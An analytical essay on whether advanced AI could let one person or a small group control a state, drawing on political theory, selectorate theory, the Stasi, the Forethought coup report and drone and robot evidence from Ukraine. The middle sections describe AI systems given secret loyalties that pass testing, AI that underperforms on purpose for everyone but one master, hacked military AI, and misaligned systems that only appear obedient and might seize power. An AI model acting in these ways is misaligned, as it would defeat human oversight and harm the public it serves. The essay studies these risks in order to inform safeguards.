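# Arguments that advanced AI could let one person or a tiny group control a state

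## Why rulers have depended on other people's obedience

The argument that advanced artificial intelligence could let one person or a small group control a state starts from the old observation that rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A government that wants to arrest its opponents or close a parliament has to send somebody. Until now it has sent soldiers and police officers, supported by clerks, signallers and drivers, and any of these people could refuse, desert, warn the victims or join a plot. Since 2025, when the research organisation Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups, several analysts have argued that obedient machines could take over this work, so a would-be ruler would need to win over far fewer people. Whether this is right depends partly on what rulers now get from other people and what they have to give in return.

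Enforcers are the soldiers, police and security officials who carry out a ruler's orders by force or the threat of it. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, which distinguishes it from elections and lawful successions, and from revolutions, in which large numbers of people take part. The plotters are often officers, but they can also come from the top of the government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader illegally takes powers that belong to others, for instance by shutting the legislature. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, did this in April 1992 when he dissolved Congress. Although he already held the country's highest office, he still needed the army's support.

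### Force and opinion

Étienne de La Boétie made the classic statement of this dependence in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552. He asked why whole nations put up with a single tyrant who has no strength except what they give him. La Boétie thought people could bring down a tyrant without violence by withdrawing their support, but that they seldom do because tyranny rests on a network of people who profit from it. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand profit under the six hundred. The tyrant deals directly with only a handful of people, but they are useful to him only because of the thousands below them.

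Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume made this a general principle. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so those who govern have only opinion to support them. Taken literally this is too strong, since an unarmed crowd can greatly outnumber a palace guard and still lose. Hume acknowledged that a sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but said he had to lead his own guards, the Mamluks or the Praetorians, "like men, by their opinion". A ruler therefore needs the consent of the people who hold the weapons, even if he can do without the consent of the wider population.

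Hume argued that a ruler cannot hold his guards by fear or pay alone, because both depend on what people already expect. One man's physical strength can frighten only a few people, and the rest of the fear he inspires comes from each person's belief that others will obey him. Likewise, people look to a man for favours only if they already expect him to hold office. So a guard's obedience depends on whether he thinks the other guards will obey. This helps explain how a regime can look solid for decades and then collapse in a week.

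The political theorist Hannah Arendt disputed the view that modern weapons had made revolution impossible. Her essay *Reflections on Violence* (1969), later expanded into the book *On Violence*, defines power as what people have when they act together, which always requires numbers, whereas a few people with weapons can use violence effectively up to a point. Arendt argued that governments have always been so much better armed than their subjects that better weapons hardly change the odds. Revolutions still succeed because this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian revolution, the weapons changed hands within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle went to see his generals and won their support through concessions. Arendt remarked that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

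Arendt allowed one exception to the old superiority of power over violence. Robot soldiers could reverse it, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She gave this idea a single sentence, which is about destroying people, much less than governing them, and assumes that somebody has built the robots and keeps them running. Roger Berkowitz took up that second point in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), a comment on military drones. He granted that no tyrant is fully autonomous, because people must build, program and maintain the machines. But he thought programmers and electricians would find their jobs far easier to justify to themselves than soldiers and secret agents do. This guess about motives is plausible, but Berkowitz offered no evidence for it.

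### Whom a ruler has to pay

Hume and Arendt leave open how many people a ruler must keep on his side and what he must give them in return. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow tried to answer both questions with selectorate theory, which they set out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In a related article, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, they define the selectorate, S, as the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition, W, as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

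In a democracy, the selectorate (the people with a say in choosing the leader) is the adult citizenry, and the winning coalition (the supporters the leader needs to stay in power) is roughly a majority of voters. In a one-party state, according to the lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2019), the selectorate is the party membership and the winning coalition is the central committee. In a junta, they are the officer corps and some critical group of generals and colonels. The same ruler can face different arrangements in different places. Leopold II governed Belgium as a constitutional monarch, but he held the Congo as a private possession in the late nineteenth century. His winning coalition there was the Force Publique, the small armed body that ran the extraction of the territory's wealth for him, so the people whose support he needed were also his enforcers.

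The size of a ruler's winning coalition, W, affects whether he spends on public goods or private rewards. For example, a ruler of one million people might have 100 million coins a year to spend. If he spends it all on roads and clinics, each inhabitant gets a benefit worth 1,000 coins, for a total benefit of ten times what he spent. If he divides the money among his coalition instead, each member gets 100 million divided by W. With a coalition of 500,000, that is 200 coins each, so his supporters prefer the roads and clinics. With a coalition of 1,000, it is 100,000 coins each, a hundred times what the roads and clinics are worth to them. The two policies are worth the same to supporters when the coalition has 100,000 members. Below that size, a ruler who wants to keep his supporters hands out private rewards, even though the country as a whole would gain more from roads and clinics.

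He does not have to hand out the whole 100 million, though. He only has to pay coalition members enough that they would not do better by defecting to a rival, as two of the theorists explained in the Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*. Suppose a rival offers each of the 1,000 the full 100,000 coins for one year if they bring him to power. Once in office, the rival can pick his own 1,000 from the whole selectorate, so if it has 100,000 people, a defector has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a place. If the ruler pays each supporter x a year and everyone looks ten years beyond the present one, loyalty is worth 11x. Defection is worth 100,000 now plus a one-in-a-hundred chance of x in each of the ten later years, or 100,000 + 0.1x. The two are equal when x is about 9,200, so the ruler can buy the whole coalition for some 9 million and keep 91 million. If the selectorate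 is only 2,000, the defector's chance rises to one in two and the ruler must pay about 17 million. The theorists therefore expect loyalty where many people are eligible and few are necessary, because every supporter knows how easily a new ruler could replace him.

Cutting the coalition from 1,000 people to ten, with S at 100,000, would save the ruler in this example almost nothing. The rival could then offer each of the ten 10 million, so the total cost of keeping them would stay at about 9 million. The ruler would have fewer people to watch and fewer who could talk, but each member would be richer and harder to do without.

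The theory's reasoning has held up better than the statistical evidence for it. The four theorists reported in their book that, across many countries, larger coalitions go with more public goods. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone re-estimated the main results with what they considered the correct method and found that the most important ones did not hold. Much of the apparent effect of W came from its correlation with democracy. The example above therefore shows what a self-interested ruler would do under stated assumptions, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how any particular government spends its money.

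### Why able deputies are dangerous

In that example, all supporters are interchangeable. Real rulers need people who can run an army or a ministry, and the abilities that make a deputy useful also make him a threat. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem, which political scientists call the loyalty-competence trade-off, in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011). One of the two explained in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) that dictators tend to prefer less competent but more loyal subordinates, because competent ones recognise the leader's weaknesses and switch sides.

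A shrewd deputy can be more likely to betray a dictator than a mediocre one, even if both are equally honest, because he can tell which plots will succeed. As an invented example, suppose plotters approach a deputy whose present job is worth 4 to him. A place in the new regime is worth 10 and execution nothing. Three plots in ten are strong enough to succeed with his help, and the rest end in his execution. A mediocre deputy cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, so joining one is worth an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 to him, less than his present job, and he stays loyal. A shrewd deputy can tell, so he joins the strong plots and gets 10 instead of 4.

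Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, links officials' loyalty to their chances of finding work under the next ruler if the dictator falls. In his model, less competent subordinates are more loyal. Dictators who care about economic performance hire abler people and lose office sooner, while those who care more about the distant future hire more of the less competent. In a newer model by Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the dictator's right-hand man can also try to replace him through a palace or military coup.

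These models are deliberately simple, and the Moscow Times column calls its own a "toy model", but there is some evidence that real rulers behave this way. *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, by Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi, studied how long cabinet ministers lasted in postcolonial Sub-Saharan Africa. A minister's risk of dismissal rose at first, then dropped once he was fully entrenched in the regime. The paper attributes this pattern to leaders' fear of insiders, who become more able to stage a coup the longer they stay in post. It attributes much of the incompetence in these governments to the same fear. The pattern fits that explanation, though dismissal records cannot show what a leader was thinking.

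The trade-off can also reinforce itself. In a later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises what he stands to lose later. He then favours loyalty even more, and better-informed subordinates lose any chance to stop a disastrous decision. An enforcer with a general's skill but without a general's concern for his own prospects would be very valuable to such a ruler, and no human candidate has reliably offered that combination.

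### Orders that pass through many hands

Even a loyal inner circle cannot carry out a coup or a crackdown alone. Other people have to move troops, draw up arrest lists, and arrange fuel and transport, and each of them has some choice about how to respond to an order. A staff officer can delay it by half a day by asking for written confirmation. A clerk can call a journalist. A company commander can keep his soldiers in barracks, as has happened in real coups.

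The more people a plot needs, the harder it is to keep secret, because one leak is enough to expose it. If a plan needs ten people in advance and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is about 90 per cent. With a hundred people it is about 37 per cent. This calculation assumes that people act independently, which they do not. Plotters choose confidants they trust, which improves the odds of secrecy. Enforcers watch one another, so one visible refusal makes the next one safer. Obedience therefore tends to hold almost everywhere or to collapse in many places at once, as Hume's account of the guards suggests.

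East Germany gives an idea of how many people a thorough dictatorship has employed. Arendt wrote that even a totalitarian ruler needs the secret police "and its net of informers" as a power base, and the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was an extreme case. The historian Jens Gieseke reports in Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), a reader on the ministry, that on 31 October 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, while the KGB had one for almost 600 in the Soviet Union. The usual figure for the Stasi's unofficial informers is 189,000, and BStU, the federal agency that kept the Stasi's files, also gives this figure.

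The number of Stasi informers is disputed. The historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk put the number of active informers at 109,000, according to a 2013 paper of the German parliament (Deutscher Bundestag). Researchers at the BStU, the Stasi records agency, then checked two of the groups he had left out, people who lent the Stasi their flats and openly loyal citizens who reported to it. In *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), they concede that the statistics count files, some of which lay untouched for long periods, but they judge the uncertainty too small to justify dropping either group. East Germany had 16 million people, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008), so Stasi staff and informers together made up one inhabitant in 57 on the higher count and one in 80 on the lower.

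Not all of the ministry's staff were enforcers in the strict sense. Gieseke notes that only a fairly small part of them dealt with dissidents, critical writers and the churches, while more and more of the rest worked on mass surveillance and its paperwork. He adds that the payroll even included shop assistants in the Politburo's housing estate. The ministry bought its staff's loyalty much as selectorate theory would suggest, with pay far above the East German average and access to special shops. It also put loyalty first in recruitment. It suspected anyone who applied on his own initiative of being a spy, and in later years more than half of the new recruits were the children of officials.

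None of this held the state together in 1989. Frustration had spread among the staff through the 1980s as the economy sank and fear of bad publicity kept them from treating opponents as harshly as before. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in Moscow unsettled them further. Gieseke describes the staff as openly helpless against the mass demonstrations, which is different from refusing an order to shoot. Though heavily armed, they resisted neither the opening of the Berlin Wall nor the crowds who occupied their offices.

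## The argument that AI could end this dependence

An army and a police force of machines that always obeyed would remove most of the risks that soldiers, clerks and deputies pose to a ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could make such forces possible, and that a very small group or even one person could then seize a state, including an established democracy. They define an AI-enabled coup as one in which AI systems supply force, planning or labour that would otherwise need human supporters. They think the people best placed to attempt one are heads of state, senior military officers and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the most advanced AI. They don't say how many of these people would want to, and they think it most plausible that a plotter would at first seek much less power.

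In the earlier example from selectorate theory, a smaller coalition cost almost as much to keep loyal. The cost disappears only if the ruler needs no supporters at all. That would be new, and Davidson and colleagues think AI could make it possible. They argue that a coup leader might start with some human backers and later replace everybody, including his closest allies, with AI systems.

### The AI that the argument assumes

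This argument is about AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, when the report came out. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that outperform the best human experts at the work that matters for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, running public administration, persuading people and breaking into computer networks. They also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Like many researchers and company leaders, they thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, but they acknowledged wide disagreement.

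They also roughly estimate how many such systems there could be. The research group Epoch AI had projected that by 2030 the largest AI company would have chips able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used its chips as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion digital workers around the clock. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end. Even a million would be eleven times the full-time staff of the Stasi. These workers would be planners, analysts and programmers, though, so robots or people would still have to make the arrests.

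Davidson stresses the difference between AI that helps people do their jobs and AI that replaces them. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that a leader whose officials merely use AI still depends on them, and that a "phase shift" comes when machines can do the job without them. Police officers who use AI to write reports and match faces, for example, can still refuse to open fire. He acknowledged that cruder systems, not far beyond present-day drones, might be enough for a coup if a sitting president supported it and pressed the army to stay out of the way.

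### How a few people could gain control of it

Powerful AI would be of little use to a plotter if his opponents had the same AI or if his own AI systems refused to take part. Davidson and colleagues therefore identify three risk factors that could put control over AI in very few hands.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group above law and institutions. A president might argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds reasonable because soldiers are also supposed to follow his lawful orders. Opponents would have to explain what the robots should do instead when the president, the courts and the legislature disagree about what the law requires, and Davidson and colleagues admit that nobody has a good answer. They also expect governments to examine such proposals less closely in a war or an emergency.

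Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create it. In their scenario, he first replaces his research staff with AI systems that openly obey him. He then orders these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. If the company's AI later designs equipment for the army, the army gets the hidden loyalty along with it. In 2025 this would have been very hard to do unnoticed, because it took a lot of skilled human work and the deception was basic and easy to discover. Davidson and colleagues expect it to become much easier once AI does the research, though they accept that detection methods will improve too.

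The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, meaning that a few people have much stronger AI capabilities than everyone else. Rising costs drive out smaller developers, and the first developer whose AI can do AI research might pull far ahead. A government might also merge the leading developers into one national project for security reasons. Access could then narrow further within the leading organisation. AI researchers now need the best models to do their work, but once AI does that work, the organisation's leaders might be the only people who still have access. They could also hide how capable their systems had become.

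Singular and secret loyalty are most dangerous once AI does much of the work of the army or the government. Exclusive access could be dangerous even before then, because a plotter could use a system more capable than anyone else's to plan a campaign or design weapons.

Each factor can help produce the others. Openly obedient AI researchers are ideal for inserting secret loyalties, because no human colleague has to know. A head of state with an exceptionally capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army and whether they would follow him in a coup. Secretly loyal AI could create exclusive access by giving its master full help and deliberately doing worse work for everyone else.

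Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with an invented scenario. In 2030 the United States puts all its advanced AI development into a single programme, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so on the advice of an AI that nobody else can consult, he has every later system made secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing because they lack comparable technology, and the army deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that he secretly controls. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. The scenario ends there and does not describe how he governs.

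### Four military paths to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways of turning these advantages into armed force. The simplest is a flawed command structure. If a country's military AI systems all obey one person, he can order them to carry out a coup without the agreement of any officer below him. This route is best suited to a head of state or a top general, who can push for the arrangement openly and call it normal military discipline.

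A company executive has no such authority, so he would have to rely on secret loyalties in the systems that the army buys. These systems would pass their tests and work normally until he gave the order. Davidson thinks this is technically much harder. In another podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he said that a general-purpose model would probably not steer the drones itself. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems and keep all of them under one person's hidden control, while military contractors reviewed the designs. The executive would also risk somebody testing a stored copy of the model years later and finding the loyalty.

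A third path is hacking. An attacker with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else could break into many military systems at once, disable some and use the rest. Davidson and colleagues suspect that AI from a single developer might design most of an army's equipment in a hurry and reuse the same software. A few flaws could then expose the majority of it, even though an army with many different kinds of equipment ought to be hard to hack all at once.

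Some readers think events have already made hacking a more realistic path. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post from May 2026, applies the argument to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic restricted it to its own staff, a few customers and selected partners who used it to protect important software. The post is right that this was a case of exclusive access, with one company deciding who could attack and who could defend. But the post also predicts that other developers will catch up, which would end the exclusivity. Hacking also gives an attacker an army only where the army already consists largely of machines.

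The last path is for a plotter to build his own force in secret. Raising a private army has always been slow and visible because it takes so many people. Davidson and colleagues think that AI able to do the weapons research, and robots able to do the factory work, could remove that obstacle. A president might hide the project inside military procurement. A company that already owned a large robot industry could switch its factories to weapons when the government moved against it. This path doesn't require the national army to have automated anything, but it needs much better technology than the other paths, because the plotter must produce new weapons fast enough to defeat an existing army.

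A plotter would not need to control the whole armed forces. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, and in the AXRP interview Davidson explained why, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that the army is behind them, and if nobody contradicts them, this soon becomes true. Hume made a similar point about a ruler's guards. Davidson thought that a plotter could succeed if 10 per cent of an automated army were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

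A lot depends on whether that 90 per cent are humans or machines. Human soldiers stand aside because they fear ending up on the losing side, but machines would do so only if their design or orders made them. Machines built to defend the government might fight on however many units seemed to have changed sides. The history of coups is therefore better evidence about a small automated force facing human soldiers than about one facing other machines.

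AI could also help with older kinds of coup that don't involve military machines. A president could replace obstructive officials with obedient AI systems. In another of the report's scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army consults so that it tells everyone the coup already has broad support.

### What has to be true

Davidson and colleagues do not set out their reasoning as a list, but the full conclusion, that one person or a handful could take a state and keep it, depends on seven premises:

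1. Machines can do the enforcers' work.
2. The machines obey one person or a small group.
3. The ruler survives the transition period, in which he has some automated force but still needs human cooperation.
4. No new group becomes indispensable, such as the engineers who maintain the machines.
5. The ruling group holds together.
6. The country can be run with the people and machines that the ruler has left.
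7. Nobody outside the group stops it, whether a foreign state, a rival company or the population.

Seizing power, holding it and governing alone are different achievements, and they need these premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Seizing power | Holding power as a small group | Governing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do the enforcers' work | Enough of it to take the capital and deter other forces | All of it, for years | All of it, and the officials' work too |
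| The machines obey | During the coup | Permanently, through repairs and updates | Permanently, with no human partner to notice a fault |
| The ruler survives the transition | Until the coup | Until he can do without human enforcers | Until he can do without any human helpers |
| No new group becomes indispensable | Nobody can switch the machines off in the first days | Yes | Yes, with no exceptions |
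| The group holds together | Until the coup has succeeded | Yes | Only until he has removed his partners |
| The country can be run | Hardly matters | At least food, power and revenue | Fully, by machines under one person |
| Nobody outside stops it | For a few days | Permanently | Permanently |

A coup can be over in days, so it needs most of the premises only in a weak form. The Forethought argument is therefore strongest as an argument about seizing power. A leader could stage an AI-enabled coup with drones and then rule through a party and a human police force. He would have a winning coalition again, and would have to pay it and fear it as other dictators do.

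One person could govern alone only if six of the seven premises were true in a strong form. If, for illustration, each of the six had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. They are probably not independent, because AI good enough to replace soldiers would probably also be good at maintaining machines and running ministries. That would bring the combined chance closer to 80 per cent.

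### Why the risk does not depend on alignment

Much of the concern about advanced AI is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Davidson and colleagues argue that the risk of a coup exists whether or not developers solve this problem. If they solve it, they can align AI with one person's wishes just as they could align it with the law or the public good. If they fail without realising it, somebody may still attempt a coup with AI systems that only appear obedient. The coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. Plotters would be less likely to try if the AI was obviously misaligned.

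This is convincing about seizing power but not about keeping it. A plotter who wrongly believes his machines are obedient could still carry out a coup, but to stay in power he would need them to be obedient, since otherwise they could overthrow him. Davidson made a similar point in the AXRP interview, saying that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it a robot army. He agreed that if everyone knew beforehand that alignment was unsolved, solving it would raise the risk of a coup by removing a reason for plotters not to attempt one.

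### Two shorter versions

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is a paper about what might follow if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade. Drawing on selectorate theory, it briefly argues that AI that followed a dictator's commands could take over the work of the coalition he now depends on. It describes much the same ways of gaining an automated army as the Forethought report: political pressure, hidden instructions planted by insiders, cyberattacks, or building a new force from scratch.

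The paper goes further in its separate discussion of holding power. A regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty would not fade as it can in a human guard. The paper makes a weaker claim than Davidson and colleagues about how few people leaders would need. It predicts that they could rely on "a much smaller coalition of supporters", not that they could do without human supporters altogether.

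The other version is *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that Hadshar, a co-author of the Forethought report, wrote for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She keeps flawed command, secret loyalties and hacking as the paths to an automated military coup, but moves the secret build-up into a separate category. In that scenario, someone has so much more skilled AI labour than everyone else that they can overpower a country through superhuman persuasion or a hidden army. She calls this "even more sci-fi". She also describes how wealth or control of information could concentrate power without a coup.

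Hadshar is concerned with a larger outcome than a coup, a world in which a few people make all the important decisions. She points out that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all of them today, so a successful coup might still fall far short of that outcome. She reports that the experts she and her colleagues spoke to disagree about whether power grabs, economic forces or the distortion of information matter most. The similarity between the three versions is weak evidence that they are right, since Hadshar helped write two of them and the third cites work by the same authors.

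### Davidson's estimate of the risk

On The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. For a future that followed existing political trends without AI, he would have said about 2 per cent. He gave the higher figure because he expected AI to keep improving quickly, saw almost no interest in regulating AI companies, and thought other institutions were failing to constrain the president. He considers company leaders and the president the people most able to attempt a coup.

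Davidson gave the same 10 per cent in the AXRP interview, called it "very made up" and outlined his reasoning. He thought some steps were fairly likely, such as only a few companies developing superintelligent AI. He gave less than even odds to others, such as a company's leader doing something as extreme as inserting a secret loyalty, or the plan then working. Two steps at 40 per cent each make 16 per cent, which he treated as roughly 10. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the president. If each route had a 16 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of a coup by at least one route would be 29 per cent. The calculation is too rough to distinguish 10 per cent from 30, so it explains his intuition more than it supports the number.

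There is also little history to check these estimates against. Davidson and colleagues note that the world saw more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have had almost none, and nobody has yet used AI of the kind they describe. Comparing the two estimates is more informative than looking at either alone. Davidson thinks AI makes a coup in the United States about five times as likely, and that most of the danger therefore comes from a technology whose use people can still influence. He and his co-authors believe that safeguards, including rules for how AI systems behave and divided command over military AI, could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them began at once.

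He said the danger will probably arise and be resolved, for better or worse, during a span of about four years within the 30, which may be too fast for voters to respond at an election. He thinks a coup could become less likely than it is today once AI systems that maintain a balance of power are in place throughout the government, the army and the economy. His 10 per cent estimate covers only the coup, and he gave no figure for how often a successful plotter would go on to govern without other people.

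## How many people automated forces would still need

Davidson and colleagues assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. Nobody has built such robots yet, and a mostly automated force is politically very different from a fully automated one. A ruler who replaces nine in ten soldiers has a smaller and probably cheaper army, but he still depends on the remaining soldiers.

### Commanders, employees and indispensable people

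The claim that a handful of people could run an automated force can refer to the people who give orders, the people the force employs, or the indispensable people, whose refusal would stop it from operating. The Stasi had one minister at its head and 91,000 full-time staff. Nobody knows how many of the 91,000 were indispensable, but it was certainly more than one and far fewer than all of them.

Automation would mainly reduce the number of employees, since very few people give the orders already. But a ruler's political position depends on how many people the ruler cannot do without, and that number need not fall at the same rate. A police force of 200,000 can carry on after a thousand officers resign. If machines did the work and 200 supervisors each oversaw 1,000 posts, the resignation of ten supervisors would leave 10,000 posts with nobody in charge.

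If 10 of a force's 200 supervisors refuse to cooperate, the effect depends on how easily the other 190 can take over their work. If they can do it by changing a setting, no single supervisor is indispensable, and the ruler is safer than he was with human police. If each supervisor has passwords or knowledge that nobody else has, the ruler needs all 200. Orders may also pass through a few points in a network, and then the people at those points can block them. A group can be indispensable even when none of its members is, because a ruler who can easily replace one technician may be unable to replace 2,000 on the same day.

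### A staffing formula

Of these numbers, only the number of employees is easy to calculate. Suppose a state's army and police have P posts today. Machines cannot do a share h of the work, so people keep those posts, and machines fill the rest. Somebody still has to oversee the machines. The supervision ratio, s, is the number of automated posts one person can oversee. Then:

remaining staff = P × h + P × (1 − h) / s

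If a force has P posts, a share h of them stays human, and one person can oversee s automated posts, the force needs P × h people to do the work themselves and P × (1 − h) / s supervisors. A force of 200,000 would be a little more than twice the size of the Stasi's full-time staff. If 5 per cent of its posts stay human and one person can oversee 100 automated posts, it needs 10,000 workers and 1,900 supervisors, or 11,900 people. If only 1 per cent stay human and one person can oversee 1,000 automated posts, it needs 2,000 workers and 198 supervisors, or 2,198 people. Even if machines did all the work, a staff of ten would each have to oversee 20,000 posts.

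| Share of work that stays human | One person oversees 10 posts | 100 posts | 1,000 posts | 20,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56,000 | 41,600 | 40,160 | 40,008 |
| 5% | 29,000 | 11,900 | 10,190 | about 10,010 |
| 1% | 21,800 | 3,980 | 2,198 | about 2,010 |
| 0% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 10 |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured h or s for a whole army, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Once supervision is reasonably efficient, the share of work that machines cannot do mostly determines how many staff are needed. With 5 per cent of the work still human, software that removed the need for supervisors would only cut the staff from 11,900 to 10,000. Teaching the machines four-fifths of the remaining human tasks would cut it to 3,980 with no improvement in supervision. Supervisors and the staff who do the remaining human work are equal in number when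 s = (1 − h) / h, which is 19 posts per supervisor at 5 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. Above that value of s, a ruler who wants fewer employees gains more from machines that can do the remaining human tasks than from machines that need less supervision.

Ten people could staff a force with 200,000 jobs only if no more than one job in 20,000 needed a human. If they worked ordinary weeks, only two or three of them would be on duty at any moment to supervise the entire force. This calculation leaves out the people who build, repair and power the machines, and the AI engineers, who could become a political power of their own.

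### Drones and their operators

The highest supervision ratios come from drone swarms, groups of drones that share information and divide up tasks among themselves. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes writers on the war in Ukraine for routinely applying the word "swarm" to any large Russian attack with Shahed drones.

On 20 January 2026, Chinese state television described a test by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, in which one soldier could control more than 200 drones. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, the software allocated the tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and attack. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) explained that the operator of such a swarm sets objectives and monitors progress, and that no human could take over 200 flight paths if the automation failed. It also said the test almost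 certainly took place in clear skies with coordinates mapped beforehand.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that the state-owned company CETC, one of China's main swarm developers, claims one person can control 96 of its drones. But CETC's own research institute has warned that a swarm that looks impressive may not be effective in combat, according to Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026), which summarised the institute's article for the state-run Global Times. The French company Thales was only beginning flight trials of its single-operator system in mid-2026, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

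In combat, each operator supervises far fewer machines. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, writes that each additional drone generally still needs another operator. She cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, that at most 1 per cent of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. If every drone needs its own operator, automation saves no staff.

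In some Ukrainian units, one operator supervises several linked drones, as Fink and Westlake (2026) describe in *NATO Drones*. Software determines which drone is best placed to continue the mission, and the operator checks what the drones have found and confirms the target. Software from Swarmer, a company in this field, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Fink and Westlake help develop such systems, so they have an interest in showing that the systems work, but in their account the operator still decides whether to attack.

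Counting only operators also leaves out many of the people involved. Steckler (2026) notes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that someone must switch on each small attack drone before it flies, and that crews load the larger ones onto catapults. A reporter for Washington Monthly (2026) who visited a Ukrainian strike unit at night saw a commander shouting orders and operators studying satellite images of the fields they were about to cross.

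It may also take several drones to fill one post. If ten drones are needed to do one soldier's work, an operator with 200 drones replaces 20 soldiers, and the supervision ratio is 20. The Chinese test therefore provides little evidence about s in the formula, even if every drone performed as the television report described.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has the largest record of robots doing soldiers' work on the ground. Its Defence Ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Hundreds of units use the robots routinely.

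In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. Bidochko describes one soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six robots were lost trying to reach him before the seventh brought him out. The army would not have sent seven rescue teams of soldiers down the same route, but a person still had to drive each robot from a distance, often for hours at a time.

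Armed robots have also held and taken ground. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldier beside it. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in total. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) adds that drones watched the area continuously and sent what they saw to a remote operator, who controlled the gun. The position therefore still needed people to operate and service the robot.

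In a less successful attack in autumn 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots, without soldiers, against Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots and a later attack might get through.

Ground robots have changed where an army's people are more than how many it needs. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the robots do not drastically reduce the number of personnel, because people still drive most of them by remote control, but that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. The war correspondent David Kirichenko, quoted in Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*, says it "takes a lot of humans"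 to deploy robots, watch them and rescue the ones that get stuck.

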